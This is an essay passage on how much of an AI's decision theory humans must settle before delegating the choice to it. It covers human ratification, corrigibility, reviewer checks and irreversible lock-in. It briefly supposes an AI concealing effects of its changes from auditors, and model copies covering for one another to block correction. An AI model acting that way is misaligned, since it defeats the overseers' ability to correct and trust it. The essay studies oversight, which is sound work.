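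A model's verdict is evidence only if the model is more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. A model trained to name FDT would do so whether or not FDT is correct, so its answer isn't evidence for FDT, even if it is repeated 100 times. Similarly, if a judge trained on Cooper's ratings later agrees with her about an argument, she doesn't gain a second opinion, because the judge was trained to agree with her. Training models on LMCA would also make their LMCA scores less useful as a test, which is one advantage of the dataset not being public.

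A verdict that comes from training can still have value. A model's arithmetic also comes from training, and people can trust it because the training rewarded correct sums. But nobody can reward correct answers about which decision theory to accept. Developers can at most reward good reasoning in general and avoid rewarding any particular conclusion, and even then the model will have read what other people concluded.

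A model's arguments have less of this problem, because people can assess an argument without knowing how the model produced it. To test how well a model writes critiques, Cooper and colleagues give it a position that already has, say, three rated critiques and ask for a fourth. Another model then rates the new critique, using the existing three and their ratings as examples. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate, and they hope to add such a test to the index, which so far tests models only on judging existing arguments.

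## What must humans settle themselves before handing the choice over?

Even a model that judged arguments perfectly would start with some way of making decisions, which its developers gave it deliberately or by accident. It would use this starting method to decide how long to investigate, whom to believe and what to risk in the meantime. Researchers disagree about how much of the method people must get right before they leave the rest to an AI.

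### The case for understanding first

Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014 and 2015 that people should understand decision theory before they build a superintelligent system. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Such a system will face situations that its programmers never tested or imagined, so good test results can't justify high confidence in it.
2. The programmers therefore need to know *why* its way of choosing should lead to good decisions.
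3. Any method that runs on a real machine is a shortcut, and nobody can tell whether a shortcut is sound without saying what it is a shortcut to.
4. For decisions, that takes a formal definition of the best available action, and no one has a satisfactory one.

Nobody could run the ideal procedure, and it would serve only as a standard. Soares and Fallenstein also don't think the right goals would be enough. An agent acts on both its preferences and its way of working out what would happen under each option, a combination they call its *optimization target*. Self-improvement makes an agent better at hitting its target, but by default it doesn't correct the target.

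The weakest step is probably the third. Perfect chess is exactly defined as following every line of play to its end and picking a move that guarantees the best result. That definition doesn't help anyone check a chess engine's moves, because nobody can follow every line. People trust strong chess engines because they win. Engineers had working steam engines decades before anyone had a theory of them, although many boilers exploded. So people can sometimes rely on a shortcut without a standard. But everyone agrees on what a chess engine's record of wins shows, while defenders of CDT and EDT disagree about what a record of results in Newcomb's problem shows.

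Soares and Fallenstein also ask what to do if the theory proves too hard or arrives too late. They allow that builders without a full formal theory could have an AI work out which decision theory people would have wanted. But the builders would have to trust the AI to choose well, and Soares and Fallenstein doubted that the understanding of the time was enough even for this. Builders who settled for causal decision theory as a stopgap would still have to define what counts as the machine's action, its alternatives and its observations. Developers of language models have never had to define these, but they also can't say which theory their models follow.

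Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with Soares and Fallenstein, has described the purpose of the research differently. He thinks it is fine for an AI to arrive at correct reasoning by accident, as long as it does arrive there and ends up safe. He sees the odd advice that CDT and EDT give as a sign that people misunderstand something basic about decision-making, and he thinks clearing this up would help them understand how optimisation works in general. That is a good reason to do the research, but a weaker reason to insist on finishing it before delegating anything.

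### Christiano's case that the need is smaller

In the 2015 essay hosted on Arbital, Christiano assumes that a capable AI could do the work of answering these questions at least as well as he could. If it would also act sensibly while still unsure, people would lose little by leaving the work to it. In a 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, he also argued that the experts disagree less than they seem to about what to build.

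Christiano classified the theories by whether they evaluate actions causally or evidentially and by whether they are updateless. He placed Yudkowsky in the causal, updateless group. He thought people were really uncertain about the causal question, but that they disagreed about updatelessness largely because they were asking different questions. In his view, philosophers want to know what makes a choice right, while AI researchers want to know what to put in a machine. He expected near-agreement on the engineering question, because even a causal decision theorist would see that building an AI that uses CDT has bad consequences.

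He admitted that philosophers probably don't think much about the engineering question. But a researcher sympathetic to CDT backed him up in an online discussion, saying they would not want AI systems that always act as CDT recommends and didn't think the few other supporters they knew would either.

Engineers who agree not to build a CDT agent can still disagree about what to build instead. One who accepts CDT would want something like Son of CDT, which still takes both boxes from any predictor that made its prediction before she began work, while one who favours UDT would want an agent that always takes one box. Updateless theories are also hard to build from a description. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has said it is unclear whether they are a real competitor to CDT and EDT yet, or just intriguing ideas that might lead to one.

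Christiano offered a rule of thumb that doesn't require a full theory: consider both the direct consequences of a decision and the consequences of other people having believed that you would decide this way. For example, someone who could do some good by revealing a secret should also count the secrets that nobody would have shared with a known gossip. He said that the more he worked through complicated cases, the closer the answers came to this rule. It might serve an AI reasonably well in everyday dealings. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give a belief that another party formed before the AI existed, and Yudkowsky and Schwarz disagree about that.

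Christiano made both arguments before any language model could discuss decision theory competently. His premise about what an AI could do is easier to accept now that the best models reliably know what each theory recommends. But their ability to do the harder work of deciding which theory to adopt remains unproven.

### Giving the AI a smaller job

Yudkowsky suggested in 2018 that people could postpone the problem by giving the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human abilities across most fields, one limited task. It would only have to stop the next AGI, which someone less careful might build three months later, from destroying the world. He agreed that a CDT agent would be unsuitable for an ambitious project such as coherent extrapolated volition, but he didn't think anyone should attempt such a project with a first AGI.

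The plan works only if the job keeps the AI away from choices on which the decision theories disagree, which is hard to ensure. To stop rival developers, the AI must deal with people and machines that will try to predict what it does. Its own developers will also predict its behavior by testing copies before they release it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that choosing the right restrictions would require understanding logical decision theories, so his plan reduces how much the developers must build in more than how much they must understand.

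A participant in a later discussion proposed restricting the AI's actions instead of its task. A *corrigible* system lets people correct it, and an AI could be corrigible about decision theory in particular. It would try to avoid actions that make sense only under a theory people might reject on reflection, and it would help people work out what they think. The participant had no view on how promising this was. The restriction would make little difference in the great majority of choices, where the theories agree. In the remaining cases the AI could ask people what to do, but a blackmailer can set a deadline too short for them to decide.

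Yudkowsky no longer publicly advocates the limited task as the remedy. In a 2025 book, he and Soares instead called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

### Is it harder to specify the search than the answer?

After Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009, he told Yudkowsky that an AI ought to be able to come up with such ideas by itself. He suggested that finding the method people use to solve these problems might be more important than finding a good decision theory, because an AI that had the method wouldn't be stuck with its builders' mistakes.

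Yudkowsky replied that the method is much harder to find than the decision theory itself. Dai had discovered a decision theory that endorses itself long before he had any idea how to write a program that discovers decision theories, and Yudkowsky didn't think this was a coincidence. Someone who understood even part of the method could run it in their head and would soon solve decision theory. He was therefore extremely sceptical of anyone who claimed to have the method but still found decision theory confusing. He said he had once tried something similar with metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, and it hadn't worked. In 2012 he asked readers to imagine someone announcing a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of computing time.

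If he is right, delegation saves no work, because writing the instruction takes more understanding than writing the theory. But his argument assumes that somebody must write the method down. Dai discovered UDT without being able to describe how he did it, so a mind can evidently use the method without a specification of it. Developers now train models to reason instead of programming each step, and the models can explain theories that no one programmed into them. But they learned those theories from people's writing, which is much easier than discovering a better one. Developers who train a model instead of specifying the method also have to recognise whether the model has learned it.

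Dai has maintained his position. In 2019 he wrote that it seems bad to use any superhuman amount of computation for anything except philosophy, at least until the philosophical work shows otherwise. Any decision theory that people install might have a flaw others can exploit, so he would have the AI look for flaws before doing much else.

### Ratification and getting "close enough"

Bostrom lists *ratification*, the human review of an AI's plans, among the design choices. One version uses an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, to predict what a *sovereign*, an AI that acts on its own judgement, would do if people switched it on. If ratification were applied to decision theory, the AI would report which theory it had chosen and what it would do differently as a result, then wait for human review.

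Bostrom noted that sponsors who saw the future the AI had in mind might become less willing to defer to it. One reader of the book objected that this drawback is trivial compared with preventing a catastrophe. The reader thought it was a more serious problem that an AI that has missed some subtle part of what people want may not know which parts of its plan to show them. Review also takes a lot of human labour for each AI, and becomes impractical once there are trillions of AI systems that think faster than their reviewers.

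Weak reviewers provide only weak protection. Suppose one in ten proposed changes to an AI's decision procedure is bad. The reviewers reject 60 percent of the bad changes and, because they don't understand the theory, 30 percent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, they approve 40 bad changes and 630 good ones, so 6 percent of the approved changes are bad, down from 10 percent before the review. They also reject 270 good changes, but the review could still be worthwhile if good changes can wait and bad ones are permanent.

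In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the builders should aim for a reliable design rather than a perfect one, so that the AI stays sane enough to recognise its own failings. An imperfect superintelligence with sound fundamentals would gradually repair itself, and would then do as much good as if it had been perfect from the start. He also considers fallbacks. For example, an AI with the goal of doing what is morally right could follow coherent extrapolated volition or shut itself down if it can't find out what is right.

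It is hard to know which fundamentals have to be sound. A CDT agent that repairs itself thoroughly still ends up as Son of CDT, so starting with CDT alone is not enough if the aim is UDT. An AI that gives several theories some credence, and can change its mind in response to an argument, can at least move from one theory to another. This standard is much lower than the one Soares and Fallenstein set, but someone still has to judge whether a given AI meets it.

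### What can a reviewer check without understanding the theory?

The most natural test is to ask the AI to list situations where its new decision theory and its old one lead to different choices, then look for choices that seem crazy. A reviewer can do this even if she has never heard of Löb's theorem. If an AI following the new theory would pay the termite blackmailer, she can refuse to approve the theory.

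*How to not do decision theory backwards* argues that this method gets the order of justification wrong. People start with a verdict about which action to choose and use it to support a claim about how to make decisions, when they should choose the action because of the reasons for it. On this view, fitting a theory to many verdicts is no less backwards.

This matters less to a reviewer than to a philosopher, because the reviewer has to decide what to allow, and she can veto an answer without committing to a view about what is rational. But if she vetoes everything that surprises her, the AI can only tell her what she already believes. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three, yet many people feel sure it makes no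 difference. A reviewer who trusted that feeling would veto the right answer. She could correct herself by playing a hundred rounds with cards, but no such experiment would settle Newcomb's problem.

She is better placed to review what a change would *do*. She doesn't need a decision theory to see that a proposal would make some commitment permanent, take away her power to reverse it or give the AI control of more money. She can also ask for a trial period. An AI might conceal such effects, but auditors know how to look for concealment. So for each part of the choice, it makes sense to ask how hard a mistake would be to undo.

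### Which mistakes could people undo later?

Some mistakes could last almost indefinitely. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains that digital error correction could preserve a detailed set of values for millions or even billions of years. If copies were kept in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all. One of its examples is an instruction to always do what a particular group of humans would have wanted. This is an indirect specification, so humans could leave an AI to work out the answer and still lock in the question it has to answer.

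| Choice | Could people undo a mistake? | Main support for this placing |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI treats its copies | Usually, by retraining all of them | Christiano's case for leaving questions until later |
| Its starting probabilities | Usually, unless some are zero or the AI is updateless | Bostrom's "close enough" |
| How it responds to threats | Only partly, once others have its code | Soares and Fallenstein's case for understanding first |
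| Its binding commitments | Not if they are permanent | Kokotajlo's commitment races |
| Who may revise the procedure | Not if the rule shuts out those who would correct it | Forethought's account of lock-in |

The experiment with Kimi K2.6 suggests that developers can change a model's attitude to its copies fairly easily while they control its training. The dangerous exception is a group of copies that cover for one another, because people can't correct mistakes that the copies hide from them. Developers should change every copy at once. Soares and Fallenstein point out that someone who can reprogram just one copy before the game gains by making it defect. With the earlier payoffs, that copy would get an extra $1,000 and the other would lose $1,000,000.

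An AI that updates on evidence can recover quickly even if it starts by giving a true hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance. If each new observation is twice as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, twenty of them bring it to about even odds. But an updateless AI keeps choosing its plans by the original one in a million, however much it has seen. People should therefore decide whether an AI will be updateless, and on what terms it may revise its earlier judgements, before they treat its starting probabilities as a detail.

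**Threats.** Developers can change how an AI responds to blackmail, but they can't recall a stolen copy, and a blackmailer may keep reasoning from the original code. The argument for understanding first is strongest here, because the policy that matters may be the one in the first version to leak. Yudkowsky's limits would also help. An AI that can't spend more than $10,000 without a human signature is a poor target for a $100 million demand, although the blackmailer may then turn to the human.

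**Binding commitments.** People can insist on reviewing any permanent commitment an AI wants to make, even before they know which decision theory is right. Such a commitment is meant to be impossible to undo, and commitment races give an AI a reason to make it early, while it knows little. Forethought's *better futures* includes explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. These would often be enough. A driver in a game of Chicken who removes the steering wheel to show he can't swerve needs it gone for only the next minute. Temporary commitments work less well against an opponent who can wait for them to expire, so an AI would sometimes have a real reason to ask for a permanent one.

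Humans must decide who may revise the AI's procedure, because every other correction depends on that choice. If the AI may revise its procedure only when its current theory recommends it, a flawed theory can block its own correction. If only certain people may approve a revision, their mistakes and private interests become part of the design. Humans can't leave this choice to the AI, because letting it pick its own reviewers would already give it power over revisions. They can make the choice without solving Newcomb's problem, but they must name the reviewers, decide how to replace them, and specify what the AI may do when none of them can answer.
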